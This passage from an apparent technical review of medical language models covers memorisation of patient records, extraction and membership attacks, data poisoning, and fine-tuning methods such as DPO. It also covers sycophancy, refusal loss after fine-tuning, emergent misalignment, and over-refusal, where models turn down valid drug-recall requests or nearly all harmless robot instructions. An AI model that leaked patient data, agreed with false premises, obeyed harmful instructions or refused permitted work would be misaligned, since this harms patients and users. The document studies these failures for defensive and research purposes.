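| Fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B | Yale patient records | 30 tokens in a row | 2.3% | 0.0% |

Memorising hospital notes is more worrying than memorising guidelines, which can be useful. Me-LLaMA is larger than its comparison model, but size alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap between them, because Meditron's memorisation rate on guidelines only doubled when the model was ten times larger.

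The low rate for the Yale records depends on the short prefix. When prompted with 500 tokens of a record, the fine-tuned model reproduced a 30-token passage 28% of the time, compared with 7% for the original model. Across 10,000 outputs, Li and colleagues found 3,192 identifiers from the records: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations.

Later training doesn't reliably erase any of this. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Meditron-7B on exam questions, up to 87% of the memorised guideline passages were the same before and after. Stopping training early only partly helps. In another Yale model, memorisation had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, but diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh.

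In a membership test, an attacker who already has a record tries to find out whether it was in the training set. Membership alone can reveal a diagnosis if, for example, the developer used only records from an HIV clinic. The simplest test uses the model's loss, which tends to be lower on text the model was trained on. Researchers report the AUROC, the probability that the test ranks a random training record as more likely to be in the training set than a random outside record. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

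In *PrivMedChat*, Bhujel (2026) ran six membership tests on a Llama 3 model fine-tuned on public medical dialogues. The AUROC was between 0.515 and 0.548, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the model reproduced none of 25 strings planted in the training data. However, a version that Bhujel had deliberately overtrained scored no higher, so the tests may have been too weak to detect memorisation.

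### What someone who knows the patient can extract

A stranger is unlikely to have the first 50 tokens of a patient's record, but a relative or a billing clerk may know when the patient saw the doctor. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues tested what such people could learn from a model (*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, 2026). They continued the pretraining of Qwen3.5-9B, a general model, on 378,035 notes from 26,948 family-practice patients, without removing names. They then prompted the model with increasing amounts of information about a patient.

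When given only public facts such as age and occupation, the model copied little and revealed diagnoses no better than chance. When given the patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and practice location, it generated notes of which 95.9% contained text copied from that patient's records. Among notes that mentioned the diagnosis, the AUROC for distinguishing patients who had it from those who did not was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV.

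A model could guess some diagnoses from age and sex, so the team also tested similar patients whose notes were not in the training set. When the model was given appointment details, its average AUROC over six diagnoses was 0.22 higher for patients in the training set than for the similar patients. When it was given only public facts, there was no difference. Most of the risk from appointment details therefore came from training on those patients' notes.

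About 36% of the memorised tokens were template text, such as standard lists of normal findings, so not all of the copying breached privacy. The study is also close to a worst case, because every training patient had at least one sensitive diagnosis and the model had no later training in conversation.

Removing names and dates would probably weaken this attack, though Ronaghi and colleagues did not test that. Removal tools can also miss identifiers. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a detection model that found 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, while dictionary tools found 97%. In the Yale study, a manual review of 200 outputs found 30 identifiers that the automatic tool had missed. Most were only the patient's gender, but the reviewers also found 98 other sensitive details, including family relationships and substance use.

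Removing every name still leaves combinations of details that point to one person. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) gives an example in which a named specialist facility, a rare diagnosis and a date of service can together identify a child with cancer.

Testers of a model trained on de-identified records must judge whether a sensitive prediction is a leak or a medical inference. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that predicts medical codes rather than text. The model often predicted HIV from a very low count of one type of immune cell, which is a reasonable medical inference. It also predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of attempts for a 48-year-old with a history of falls and little else on record. The researchers flagged that case for further testing because nothing in the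 prompt justified the prediction.

### What the protections cost

Deduplication takes little computing time but is harder to do well on patient records. Clinicians often copy old text into new notes, and in the study by Ronaghi and colleagues, 37.5% of the revealing, patient-specific passages appeared in more than one note about the same patient. A program that deletes near-copies could also delete an important change, such as a new dose. Repeating the best documents in the training data, as Baichuan did, is reasonable for guidelines but not for patient records.

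A hospital can instead keep the model's weights (its trained parameters) on its own machines and restrict who may use the model. Outside researchers then can't examine it, and other hospitals can't benefit from it. Restricting access to the weights also doesn't stop the attack that uses appointment details, because the attacker needs only those details and the ability to send prompts, and billing staff may have both.

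Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit on how much one training example can affect the model. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one example. For any set S of possible trained models:

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. To protect privacy, the developer caps each example's influence on a training step and then adds random noise. Bhujel used values of ε from 1 to 7. At 1, including or removing one example can change the probability of a given training result by a factor of about 2.7, but at 7 the factor is about 1,100, which is a weak guarantee. The guarantee also applies to single examples, so a patient with many notes has less protection.

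The noise kept Bhujel's private models from learning much about answering research questions. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical papers, from 55.4% to 64.2%, while the private models scored between 53.4% and 55.4%. The private models answered "yes" far too often, which Bhujel attributes to the noise. But the original model had the same fault, so the noise probably kept training from correcting it. The private models improved at predicting doctors' replies, though less than the ordinary fine-tuned model. Private training also takes more computation.

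### A working checklist

1. Record where each document came from, when it was downloaded, who added it and whether a language model rewrote it. Include fine-tuning examples and staff contributions, since *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* describes a scenario in which an insider plants the bad data. If a false claim turns up later, the developer can then find everything else from the same source.

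2. Start from a list of approved sources, such as guideline bodies and journals, rather than from the whole web. Where only a few documents cover a disease, a clinician should read them. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends checking the origin of retrieved documents too, because a retrieved page can contain instructions that change the model's behaviour.

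3. Remove duplicates within each patient's record as well as across the collection, and check a sample of the deletions by hand.

4. Test for false beliefs with whole consultations as well as direct questions. If possible, compare the model with one trained in the same way on trusted text.

5. Run extraction tests after every training stage and before releasing the weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Try several levels of knowledge about the patient and include similar patients from outside the training set. If the model reveals more about the training patients, keep the weights private and retrain without the exposed records. Repeat the tests if live conversations later become training data.

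## Fine-tuning on example consultations and on doctors' preferences

Developers teach a model to conduct a consultation by fine-tuning it on examples. Many then train it on pairs of answers, so that it writes more like the better answer in each pair.

### How a consultation becomes training examples

Suppose the person with the swollen lip consults a doctor, who asks about new medicines, learns about the blood pressure pill and tells them to get emergency care. This consultation has two rounds, and each becomes a training example. In the first example, the model receives the patient's opening message, and the target is the doctor's question. In the second, it receives the conversation up to and including the patient's reply about the pill, and the target is the advice to get emergency care. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Prefix-Enhanced Large Language Models with Reused Training Data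 in Multi-Turn Medical Dialogue*, split real consultations from a Chinese online platform in this way. Their 310,000 gynaecology dialogues contained 1.77 million rounds.

For each example, training reduces this loss:

loss = −(1/N) × sum over all tokens of [m × ln p(token | all earlier tokens)]

Here m is 1 for a token in the doctor's reply and 0 for any other token, and N is the number of tokens in the reply. The model still reads the patient's words before it predicts the reply, but it doesn't need to learn to produce them, because a real patient will write them. If m were 1 everywhere, much of the training would go into predicting patients' messages, including their spelling mistakes and wrong guesses.

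AMIE, a diagnostic model from Google, is an exception. Tu, Palepu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, trained it on both the doctor's and the patient's turns because it also had to play patients during training. They sampled about three turns for each role from each dialogue and ignored turns shorter than 30 characters. This filter removes empty replies such as "okay", but also short questions such as "Any new medicines?", which has 18 characters.

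In training, the model learns to continue conversations in which a real doctor gave the earlier replies, but when patients use it, those replies are its own, so an early mistake can lead to a conversation unlike any in the training data. Ma and colleagues found that their fine-tuned model sometimes repeated its previous replies. When they told it not to repeat itself only once, at the start, the instruction stopped working after several rounds. When they inserted the instruction before every reply, repetition fell but more replies went off topic. They then trained a small add-on network to steer each reply, which raised the average quality score from 3.64 to 3.80 out of 5. This is weak evidence about whether the repetition stopped, because a small general model gave the scores and only the best reply in each dialogue counted.

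### Real, copied and simulated consultations

Real consultations show what patients say and what doctors ask, but they are hard to obtain and share. Ma and colleagues couldn't send dialogues to outside models such as GPT-4, even for scoring, because of the privacy rules of the platform they used. Transcripts of real speech are also messy. AMIE's training data included 98,919 transcripts of clinic visits in the United States, with an average of 150 turns each, and Tu and colleagues describe interruptions, slang, sarcasm and unexplained references. A doctor who can see a swollen lip doesn't need to ask about it, so a model trained on the transcript may not learn to ask. Rare conditions also seldom appear in real consultations.

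Answers copied from a stronger model are cheap and tidy. For the Aloe models, described below, developers had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model expand about 420,000 existing questions and answers into worked explanations. About half were based on abstracts of biomedical papers, and most of the rest came from medical exams. The developers usually supplied the correct answer, and for some question sets they had the model try again until its conclusion matched. This helps keep the final answer correct, but the steps leading to it can still be wrong. The new model can also pick up the stronger model's habits, including answering without asking questions first.

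Self-play produces whole consultations without a doctor or a patient. For AMIE, it worked as follows:

1. A program searched the web for the typical patients, symptoms and treatment of a disease. AMIE turned the results into a written case.
2. AMIE played both the patient, who knew the case, and the doctor, who did not. The doctor could ask at most two questions per turn. A third copy of AMIE, the moderator, decided when the conversation was over.
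3. A fourth copy, the critic, knew the correct diagnosis and commented on the doctor's replies. The doctor then repeated the consultation from the beginning, using the comments. This happened twice.
4. The team added the improved dialogues to the fine-tuning data, trained a new version of AMIE and started again.

Each round of fine-tuning used 11,686 simulated dialogues covering 5,230 conditions, far more than any clinic would see. Generating them mostly takes computing time, but errors are hard to notice because one model, AMIE, plays every part. If AMIE has learned something false about a disease, the simulated patient, doctor and critic may all repeat it. The simulated patient also answers honestly, while real patients forget things or leave them out. Because the critic is given the diagnosis, its comments can lead the simulated doctor to ask questions that nothing in the conversation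 has yet justified.

In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, the later journal version, specialists rated AMIE above primary care doctors on 30 of 32 measures in text consultations with actors playing patients. Its advantage in diagnosis seems to have come from interpreting the answers rather than asking better questions. When Tu and colleagues gave it the transcripts of the doctors' consultations, its diagnoses were about as accurate as those from its own consultations. AMIE also went through a three-step analysis before each reply, so the comparison with doctors can't show how much self-play contributed.

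### Why single answers teach a model not to ask

In single-turn data, each example is one question followed by one complete answer. Suppose 1,000 examples begin with a short complaint, and the doctor replies with immediate advice in 990 and a question in 10. Training rewards the model for matching the doctors' replies, so if nothing else in the messages distinguishes these cases, the loss is lowest when the model asks a question 1% of the time. If the developer then sets the model to always write the most probable reply, it will never ask a question.

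Medical fine-tuning data often contains few dialogues. Of the 1.6 million medical examples used for the Aloe models, 3,641 were dialogues, or 0.22%. A small share can still have some effect, since Zhongjing asked questions even though single answers far outnumbered consultations in its data. However, doctors had also ranked its answers partly on initiative, which may have encouraged the questions. To measure the effect of dialogue properly, a developer would have to train several copies of a model on different shares of it and count how often each copy asks questions.

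A related fault arises when a developer keeps the patient's first message and the doctor's final advice from a real consultation but drops the questions and answers in between. The doctor in the example then appears to know about the blood pressure pill without being told. A model trained on many such examples learns to state facts about patients that they never mentioned. The examples should keep the whole conversation, and some should begin with a message that already contains enough information, so that the model doesn't learn to question everyone.

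### Facts the base model does not know

A fine-tuning example may state a fact that the base model never learned, such as the dose of a rare drug. Researchers had long suspected that such examples encourage guessing, because they train the model to assert things that its existing knowledge doesn't support. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this with general knowledge questions, such as where a town is located.

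They first asked a base model, Google's PaLM 2-S, each question 170 times with varied prompts. If it never gave the right answer, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested them on other questions. The models learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As they did learn them, they got worse at questions they could previously answer. A simple equation described the results well:

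accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the dataset that is known facts the model has learned to answer in training, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the dataset is unknown, a model that has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones should score about 40.6%. Once it has learned the unknown facts too, it should score about 36.4%.

Most of the harm came late in training. A model fine-tuned only on unknown facts scored 37.5% when the team stopped at the best point, after five to ten passes through the data, but 25.8% after 50 passes. On questions that the base model had always got right, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Removing the unknown examples also prevented most of the damage. Training on facts that the model sometimes got right gave better results than training only on the facts it knew best, probably because it taught the model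 to use knowledge it was unsure of.

Gekhman and colleagues counted wrong answers as hallucinations. Their models weren't trained to say "I don't know", so the study can't show whether a model with that option would have guessed more. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two findings by other teams that help explain how learning new facts leads to hallucinations. Kang and colleagues found that when a fine-tuned model can't answer a question, it imitates the responses paired with unfamiliar examples in training. In later work, Sun and colleagues found that after a model learns a new fact, it becomes more likely to use the words of that fact even in unrelated contexts. The first finding suggests that if the training answers to unfamiliar questions say "I don't know", the model should learn to say so too. Most of this research used short factual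 questions, so the size of the effect in a medical consultation is uncertain.

Medical developers disagree about whether to teach new facts through continued pretraining or fine-tuning. Kawakami and colleagues, who made the Japanese model described below, cite Gekhman and colleagues as a reason to use continued pretraining. The Aloe team considered continued pretraining ineffective and relied on fine-tuning for medical knowledge, making four passes through the data. A cautious developer can test the base model several times on each fact in the fine-tuning examples, and move the facts it never gets right to continued pretraining or to a document collection for retrieval.

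### Learning from comparisons

Writing a good consultation takes a doctor much longer than choosing the better of two answers. For preference training, the fine-tuned model writes two or more answers to the same question and a doctor marks the best one. This way, doctors can express judgements that are hard to write down as rules, such as how likely a blocked airway must be before they send someone to hospital. *Clinical large language model centered on electronic medical records* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward meant to capture such risk thresholds, among other qualities.

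Doctors should compare replies according to the behaviour the model is meant to learn. A hurried doctor may well prefer a friendly, complete answer about antihistamines to a one-line question about new medicines. The instructions to doctors should therefore explain when a question is the better reply.

A reward model trained on these rankings gives each answer a score r. The usual assumption is that the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer:

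P(A preferred to B) = σ(r of A − r of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

If two answers have equal scores, the probability that either is preferred is 0.5. The reward model's loss is −ln σ(r of preferred − r of rejected). Reinforcement learning then trains the medical model to write high-scoring answers and penalizes it for moving too far from the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a poorly trained reward model can greatly affect the result.

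Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the best possible solution to the reinforcement learning problem has a known form:

new probability of an answer ∝ reference probability × e^(r/β)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference. Solving for r gives:

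r = β × ln(new probability / reference probability) + a term that depends only on the question

Both answers in a pair respond to the same question, so the last term cancels when one subtracts their scores. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can calculate:

DPO loss = −ln σ(β × [log-ratio of preferred answer − log-ratio of rejected answer])

The log-ratio of an answer is ln(new probability / reference probability). Before training, the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Suppose that after training with β = 0.1, the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred answer and −1 for the rejected one. The preferred answer is now about 7.4 times as probable as before, and the rejected answer about 0.37 times as probable. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. Since σ(0.3) is about 0.574, the loss is about 0.55. If the two log-ratios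 were swapped, the loss would be about 0.85, and this pair would have a stronger effect on the next training step.

DPO is simpler and more stable than reinforcement learning with a reward model, and Rafailov and colleagues found it at least as effective in tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters. But it usually learns from a fixed set of pairs, so nobody grades the new answers that the model starts to write during training. Its loss also depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-ratios, so the loss can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less probable. For example, log-ratios of −1 for the preferred answer and −4 for the rejected one give the same margin of 0.3 as +2 and −1.

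### Preferred-MedLLM: keeping accuracy while explaining

The second weakness is relevant to Preferred-MedLLM-Qwen-72B, a Japanese model. In *Stabilizing Reasoning in Medical LLMs with Continued Pretraining and Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Kawakami, Suzuki and Iwasawa (2025) first continued pretraining Qwen2.5-72B on Japanese medical text. The resulting model did well on licensing exam questions, but less well when it had to explain its reasoning before answering.

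They then added preference training, though no doctor ranked the answers. For each question from exams up to 2017, a verified explanation ranked first, the model's own response ranked second if it reached the right answer, and any response with a wrong answer ranked last. They used a variant of DPO that adds the ordinary next-token loss on the preferred answer, which discourages the model from making that answer less probable. The table shows scores on the 2018 to 2022 exams.

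| Model | Answer only | Explanation, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80.2% | 71.0% |
| With continued pretraining | 86.7% | 83.4% |
| With continued pretraining and ordinary DPO | 86.8% | 84.8% |
| With continued pretraining and the DPO variant | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| With the DPO variant alone | 83.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 80.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o | 86.6% | 88.1% |

Continued pretraining supplied most of the gain in the first column, and preference training removed the remaining drop in the second. That drop may have occurred mainly because the base version had little training in following instructions. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the general version that Qwen's developers had already trained to follow instructions, did better when it had to explain, as did GPT-4o. Kawakami and colleagues did not test whether ordinary instruction tuning would have fixed the problem.

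The exam also scored only the final answer, so a model that gave a false explanation but chose the right option would have received full marks. The results show that accuracy was stable, but they don't show whether the explanations could be trusted.

### The Aloe recipe: tuning, merging and alignment

*The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues, 2026) describes four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, two built from Llama 3.1 and two from Qwen2.5. The team published its data, code and models, so other developers can repeat each step.

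They began with supervised fine-tuning on about 2 million examples, a fifth of them general ones to limit catastrophic forgetting. Next they merged each medical model with the official instruction-following version of the same base model. For each of the two, they calculated how far every parameter had moved from the base:

change = fine-tuned parameter − base parameter

They dropped a random share of these changes and scaled up the rest to compensate. They then kept only the largest changes. Where a parameter had changed in opposite directions in the two models, they kept the direction with the larger total change. Finally, they added a weighted average of the remaining changes to the base model.

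The medical model had about 88% of the total weight in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen merge but only 20% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama merge. Compared with the official versions, average exam scores rose by 2.2 points for that Qwen model and 0.1 points for that Llama model. Among the smaller models, the gain was also larger where the medical weight was higher, at 3.4 points with a weight of 92% and 0.7 points with a weight of 45%. This pattern may have another cause, since both of the larger gains were on Qwen models, and the team suspects that Meta had already trained its official Llama models on medical data.

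The last stage was DPO with β = 0.1. The team split about 252,000 preference pairs into five parts and trained on them in turn, using the model trained on each part as the reference for the next. A second round of DPO used only prompts designed to trick a model into giving dangerous answers. Afterwards, the large Llama model gave unsafe answers to 7% of such prompts, compared with 15% for the official version, and the large Qwen model to 8%, compared with 14%. The rate for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 17% to 22%.

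GPT-4, not doctors, had ranked the medical answers in the training pairs. To find out what doctors preferred, the team asked 49 of them to choose between pairs of answers to health questions from Reddit. None of the six comparisons among the two large Aloe models and the two official models showed a significant difference. With 695 choices in all, or about 116 per comparison, a model needed to win roughly 59% of the time to reach significance, so the study could have missed a modest preference, though it found no sign of a large one. Doctors also judged only single replies, so the study can't show whether a model would have asked a useful question and acted on the answer.

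### Agreeing with a user who is wrong

The person with the swollen lip might write, "It's just an allergy, so which antihistamine is strongest?" A model can give a helpful-sounding answer without challenging the mistaken belief behind the question. This is an example of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy.

Preference training can make sycophancy worse. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and if they rank those answers higher, the model learns to agree. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* describes sycophancy as helpfulness taken to the extreme, because treating the user as right makes a model seem more helpful. The harm can go beyond false facts. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* gives the example of a patient who fears having caught HIV from a door handle. A model may list unlikely ways this could happen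 and offer reassurance, which feeds the fear that treatment is meant to challenge.

In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would act on a false premise that they had the knowledge to reject. They chose 50 drugs with both a brand name and a generic name, which the models had matched almost perfectly in earlier tests. They then asked each model to write a persuasive letter saying that the brand-name drug had new side effects and that people should take the generic instead. The request makes no sense because both names refer to the same drug.

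GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, and Llama3-8B complied with 47. Llama3-70B did best, but rejected only 21. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may behave differently. An ordinary knowledge test would not reveal this failure, because these models would pass it.

Telling the models in the prompt that they could refuse raised rejections to 31 of 50 requests for GPT-4o and 32 for GPT-4, but made little difference to the Llama models. When the prompt also told the models to recall how the two drug names were related, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected 47 of 50 requests and gave the right reason. Llama3-8B mostly refused without explaining why, which would leave a confused patient no better informed. Developers can't write a reminder in advance for every mistake a patient might make.

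Fine-tuning taught models to reject these requests without the two additions to the prompt. The team collected 300 good rejections that larger models had written with both additions, paired each with the original request without them, and trained two smaller models on these pairs. Training Llama3-8B took less than an hour and cost under $10. On cancer drugs that were not in the training data, rejections rose from 12% to 100% for GPT-4o-mini and from 30% to 99% for Llama3-8B. GPT-4o-mini rejected 79% of the requests for the right reason, and Llama3-8B 70%. The improvement carried over to other things with two names, such as writers with pseudonyms, and scores on general and medical exams hardly changed.

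The fine-tuned models also refused some valid requests. The team wrote 20, half of them based on real drug safety recalls. GPT-4o-mini refused 5 and Llama3-8B refused 8. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training did not cause excessive refusal, since the models gave an explanation each time. That seems too generous, because a model that refuses a quarter or more of reasonable requests could keep a patient from learning about a real recall, though 20 requests are too few for a precise rate. All 300 training examples showed a rejection, so the loss never penalised a model for refusing too much. A developer who repeats this repair should add valid requests in similar wording, with helpful answers, and then test the model on both kinds of request.

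## When medical training weakens a model's refusals and values

Most general chat models have had safety training before a medical developer starts work on them. This training teaches them to refuse dangerous requests, such as questions about how to poison someone without leaving a trace. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken those refusals even when the new examples are harmless and the developer doesn't intend to weaken them.

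### Why harmless examples can do this

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats the problem as catastrophic forgetting, where safety is the first task the model learns and the developer's data is the second. As with other abilities, the training loss does not protect refusals if the new examples contain none. The examples may also teach compliance directly, since the doctor in a typical medical dataset answers every question.

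Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations between patients and doctors from the dataset behind ChatDoctor, an early medical chatbot. The original model gave no harmful answers to the 520 harmful instructions in a test called AdvBench. After training on about 4,000 examples, it gave harmful answers to 30% of the instructions. On a second test the rate rose from 1% to 39%, with some of the largest increases in malware and fraud, which have little to do with medicine. The same training barely changed the AdvBench rate for a small Gemma model (0.6% to 1.4%) or a Qwen model (0.4% to 0.8%), so a developer can't assume that one base model will react like another.

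Farn and colleagues' data may be less benign than they describe. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), Shi, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol grade 100,000 consultations from the same ChatDoctor release, and it rated only 28% of the doctors' replies as relatively safe for patients. Some of the damage to Llama may therefore have come from careless advice, not just from forgetting. Careless advice can't be the whole explanation, though, because *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports weaker refusals after fine-tuning on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

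### Fourteen medical models in a simulated hospital room

The broadest comparison of medical models with their general counterparts comes from *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026), which gave 72 models control of a simulated robot in a room with three patients, a nurse and a visitor. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, one at a time, and could either refuse or reply with commands for the robot. There were 30 instructions in each of nine categories, including theft, breaches of privacy and delays in emergencies. One instruction was to ignore a sounding alarm.

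GPT-5.4 judged whether each response violated the ethical principles of the American Medical Association. The mean violation rate was 54.4%, and models ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%. The median was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for models with downloadable weights, the kind medical developers usually build on. Newer and larger models tended to do better. Models refused instructions to steal or destroy things more reliably than instructions to delay emergency care or change a device's settings, probably because these sound more like ordinary hospital work.

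Fourteen of the models were medical ones, each paired with a general counterpart. The medical model had the lower violation rate in seven pairs. On average its rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.451). The average hides changes in both directions:

| Medical models | Violation rate compared with the general counterpart |
|---|---|
| UltraMedical | Lower |
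| Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe | Higher |
| MedGemma 4B | Higher |
| MedGemma 27B | Lower |

Medical training therefore seems to matter less than how the developer does it. The result for Aloe is surprising because its developers gave it an extra round of safety training. A model that refuses in conversation may not refuse when a task requires commands in a fixed format. Nakao and Takemoto cite earlier evidence that models refuse less when they have to produce structured output.

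A model can get a low violation rate by refusing everything, so the researchers also tested the models on a harmless rewrite of each instruction. On average, the models refused 11.9% of these, and 44 of the 72 refused fewer than 10%. Violations and needless refusals were not significantly linked across all the models. Within the Claude family, however, models with fewer violations tended to refuse more harmless instructions (correlation −0.89 over seven models), and the Gemini family showed a similar pattern.

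Nakao and Takemoto added a reminder to be responsible to the prompts of the 17 models with violation rates above 80%, but the mean violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminder, MedGemma 4B refused 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%.

These rates don't show how often a medical chatbot would harm a patient. The robot existed only in simulation. The researchers switched off extended reasoning wherever they could, so models that people normally use with reasoning might do better. OpenAI models wrote the instructions, checked them and judged the responses, and the researchers checked only 45 responses by hand. Some instructions are debatable, such as one telling the robot to increase the oxygen from a life support machine immediately, which a nurse might have good reason to say. The 14 medical models come from only six families, so the study could have missed a moderate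 average effect.

### MedSafetyBench and the patient's side of safety

Nakao and Takemoto took their ethical standard from *MedSafetyBench* (Han, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), which used the same medical principles to define what a safe medical model should refuse. Most requests in the benchmark concern misconduct by clinicians. An earlier version of the work, *Towards Safe Large Language Models for Medicine*, found that medical models readily complied with harmful requests, both general and medical. Fine-tuning the models on examples of safe answers made them significantly safer.

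A model could pass this test and still fail the person with the swollen lip, because asking what to take is not a harmful request. PatientSafetyBench, a later test, covers risks to patients such as harmful advice, misdiagnosis and overconfidence. A developer of a public chatbot needs both kinds of test, because a model may refuse to help falsify a record and still tell someone with a blocked airway to wait until morning.

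### When wrong medical advice changes behaviour elsewhere

A model that has lost its refusals complies with more harmful requests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this failure from emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad example causes harmful behaviour on many other subjects. For example, a model trained to give subtly wrong medical advice might recommend fraud to someone who asks how to earn money quickly.

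Betley and colleagues described the effect in 2025 after training models on insecure computer code. Turner and colleagues then produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. Researchers usually fine-tune a model on such a dataset and then ask it questions on unrelated subjects. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) points to a control in which harmless versions of the same datasets did not produce comparable misalignment. The misalignment therefore comes from what the examples teach, and not just from the extra training.

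Estimates of how common the effect is vary widely. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and it was concentrated in DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion parameters. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), all four models tested became misaligned after training on each of three datasets, one of them bad medical advice. Some of the four had behaved much better than others beforehand because of their pretraining text, but this gave them no real protection. The studies probably differ in their training data and in how much bad behaviour counts as misalignment.

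One proposed explanation is that the model learns a character. A model can become more likely to give wrong medical advice by learning a special rule for medicine or by becoming more inclined to harm people in general, and the second change may be easier to learn. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes some supporting evidence from researchers who found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as "evil". The further fine-tuning moves a model along one of these directions, the more strongly the model shows the trait. The researchers propose using the directions to screen datasets before training. Why such narrow training affects behavior so broadly remains an open question.

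The effect seems fairly easy to prevent or reverse, at least on the surface. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models learned the intended task before they became misaligned. Stopping training early avoided misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. Lowering the learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) notes that other researchers have found several quick ways to realign an affected model.

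However, *Knowingly Wrong* cites a 2026 study in which diluting the bad examples with good ones, or fine-tuning on good ones afterwards, only hid the bad behaviour. The models looked normal in general tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original training data. In medicine, if the bad examples were consultations, the prompts that bring the behaviour back are the ones that patients will write.

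These experiments used collections of consistently bad advice, whereas the mistakes in an honest developer's dataset are scattered and inconsistent. A few wrong doses among thousands of good answers are therefore more likely to lead to poor medical advice than to malice. Still, if a developer finds that one source was systematically wrong, relying on the good data to cancel it out is risky. It is safer to remove that source, retrain from the last saved model that wasn't trained on it, and test the new model with both medical and general questions. Saving copies of the model during training also lets the developer find when the behaviour began.

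### Comparing the repairs

The simplest repair is to mix examples of safe behaviour into the fine-tuning data. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested how few examples are needed. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on 20,000 general instructions and scored its answers to harmful prompts from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful). Without safety examples, the average score was 2.37. Adding 150 randomly chosen ones reduced it to 1.48, and adding 150 refusals spread evenly over different kinds of harm reduced it to 1.19. With 1,000 examples the score fell to about 0.5, but the model also refused more harmless questions.

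Shi and colleagues trained models on mixtures of safe examples and unscreened medical consultations. To create safe examples, they had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite doctors' replies to be safer without becoming needlessly unhelpful, and clinicians reviewed 25,000 of the results. They combined these with other selected examples. The table shows how the share of safe data affected Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. Safe answers are those a judge model rated as safe on PatientSafetyBench. HealthBench is OpenAI's 2025 test of health conversations, scored with criteria written by physicians.

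| Share of safe data | Llama: safe answers | Llama: HealthBench | Qwen: safe answers | Qwen: HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 19.9% | 69.7% | 33.5% |
| 50% | 55.6% | 21.3% | 78.5% | 34.2% |
| 100% | 74.7% | 19.8% | 86.3% | 33.0% |

Up to one half, safety and medical quality rose together, probably because the rewritten replies were also medically better. Beyond that, safety kept rising while the HealthBench score fell by only slightly more than a point. The safest Llama still gave unsafe answers to a quarter of the questions.

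The team's method for selecting safe examples is less convincing. It gives more weight to examples that help the model predict the clinician-reviewed answers. With Llama, it beat the best rival method by 4.6 percentage points. But training on a random 80% of the candidate examples, chosen without regard to safety, beat training on all of them by 5.6 points. Chance or the shorter training may explain that difference, and could also explain much of the method's lead.

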